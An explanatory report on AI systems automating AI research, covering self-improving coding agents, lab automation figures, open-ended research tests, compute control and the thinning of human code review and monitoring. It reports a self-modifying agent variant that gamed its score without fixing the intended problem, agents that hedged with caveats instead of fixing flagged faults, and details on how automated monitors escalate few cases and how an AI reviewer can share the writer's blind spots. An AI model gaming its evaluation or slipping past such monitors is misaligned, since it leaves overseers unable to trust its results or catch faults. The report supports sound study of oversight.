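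The system starts with a single coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps any version that runs and can still edit code, even one with a poor score, because later versions may build on it. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

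After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. The system improved only the tools and procedures around the language model, not the model itself.

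The researchers ran the agents in isolation under time limits and recorded every change in the archive so that people could trace and reverse it. The agents could not alter the rules for selecting variants. In a side experiment, one variant nevertheless gamed its measure, earning a high score without fixing the intended problem.

Later systems have removed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. AlphaEvolve has inspired open-source versions, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, but the division of labour between programmer and system has stayed much the same. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer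 still supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their own research they hand to AI. The figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code (May 2026) | Lines added to the company's production code | Counts lines, whatever their quality or importance |
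| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August 2026) | Work that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August 2026) | Agents' running time, in units of eight hours | An agent can run for hours and achieve little |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

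The second figure uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at level 4. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 3 or above in August, so close human direction was still the most common arrangement. None of the work was at level 5.

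The share at level 4 had been under 1% in February. Anthropic's models based their ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so they could have missed guidance that people gave in person. A constant error of this kind would not explain such a steep rise, but staff may have started to write down more of what they delegated. Outsiders could check by rating a sample of the records themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its employees have.

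OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs supervision. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers its agents could replace.

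### More automation without twice the speed

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This may seem hard to reconcile with the eightfold increase in code, or with a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

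One explanation is that a project's slow steps limit how fast it can go. Suppose a 16-week project consists of eight weeks of coding and eight weeks of deciding what to try and waiting for results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes nine weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would take eight weeks.

Anthropic's assessments of its own pace deserve some scepticism. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case about the risks of automated research and found that its evidence was inadequate. METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey, and noted that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. These criticisms do not refute the September finding, but any such estimate has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of extra staff and computing power.

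AI does best when someone else has set the goal and the way to score it. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

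The gains also depend on how many easy improvements remain. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up training code that people had already improved dozens of times. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit.

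### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no ready-made score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas language models adopt and the other on detecting changes in the data given to a model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

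Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, but their judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking their methods. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

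Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms, so prejudice is unlikely to explain the rejections.

A bigger uncertainty is how much these failures matter for building better models. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much depends on improving well-defined scores. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could contribute a great deal without good research judgement.

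Anthropic also thinks its models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked its models, including Mythos Preview, for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be useful for second opinions, but the test does not show that they should replace the researcher.

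### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Laboratories already use AI to improve AI, but that alone does not mean progress will keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs become inputs to its later development, and AI has had such loops for a long time. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI is enough to speed up progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, do not grow.

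A feedback loop can therefore be real but too weak to sustain an acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's capability has just doubled in 12 months. The better AI makes research $s$ times as fast. But the next doubling takes $h$ times as much work, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. If staff and computing power stay the same, the next doubling takes

$$12 \times \frac{h}{s} \text{ months}.$$

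With $h = 2$ and $s = 1.5$, this is 16 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping. With $s = 3$, it is 8 months, and progress speeds up. Even automating all the research would not guarantee an acceleration, since $h$ could still be larger than $s$.

None of the laboratories' figures measures $s$ or $h$. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. We can't tell from these figures whether progress would keep accelerating if the laboratories stopped adding people and machines.

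### Priorities and computing power

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a wider study of about 400,000 coding sessions, similarly found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

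But decisions about how to do something can affect what gets done. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, people chose the questions, and the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours after weak tests on small datasets. A research manager who read only the final report might conclude that those ideas had failed. If this happened across hundreds of projects, agents would determine which ideas the manager could choose from, even though she still set the priorities.

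Control over computing power is more direct, because an agent cannot run without computing power. OpenAI used this control after the Hugging Face attack by pausing some training for two weeks. On 7 August, it also moved Astra, its most capable model, to more secure research systems after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

Over the following week, the computing power for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total barely changed. OpenAI's managers could restrict a particular model quickly, but to slow research as a whole, they would also have had to decide what to do with the spare machines.

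### When approval becomes nominal

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as she did in 2024, reading it all at the same pace would take eight times as long. The bottleneck is partly reassuring because it means reviewers are still holding some changes back.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on claude.ai.

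An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults. If their failures are independent, only 1% of faults escape both. If they miss the same faults, 10% escape, and the reviewer catches nothing that the writer missed. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might help, although models trained on similar data could still have similar weaknesses.

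Monitoring depends on AI in the same way. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. People see the most serious cases if the automated review ranks them well, but they may never see an example of a new kind of behaviour that it misclassifies.

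Review becomes a formality when the reviewer would approve almost anything she is likely to receive. A laboratory could test for this by planting known faults in proposed changes and counting how many its reviewers catch as the number of changes rises. Neither company's automation figures include this measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions, partly to show whether oversight is keeping pace.

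Reviewers also have to understand the work well enough to question it. Researchers at OpenAI now ask one another for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because coding agents answer many of the questions. This saves time, but people used to learn from those conversations how other parts of the system worked. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

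### Taking the work back

People's decisions increasingly depend on what agents have tested, summarised or flagged. This has given agents more control than people chose to give them, though the shift is less obvious than an agent overriding a laboratory's choice of research direction, which the published figures do not show. A laboratory can still reverse a bad change to its code if it knows which change was responsible, but a fault that one model introduces into its successor's training may be harder to trace.

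Outsiders may not know that an earlier model helped build a new one. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this contribution. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. A public record of what each model contributed to the next would give investigators somewhere to start.

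A laboratory could also give agents less of the work, but it might then fall behind its rivals. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. No such verification system exists yet, and Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.
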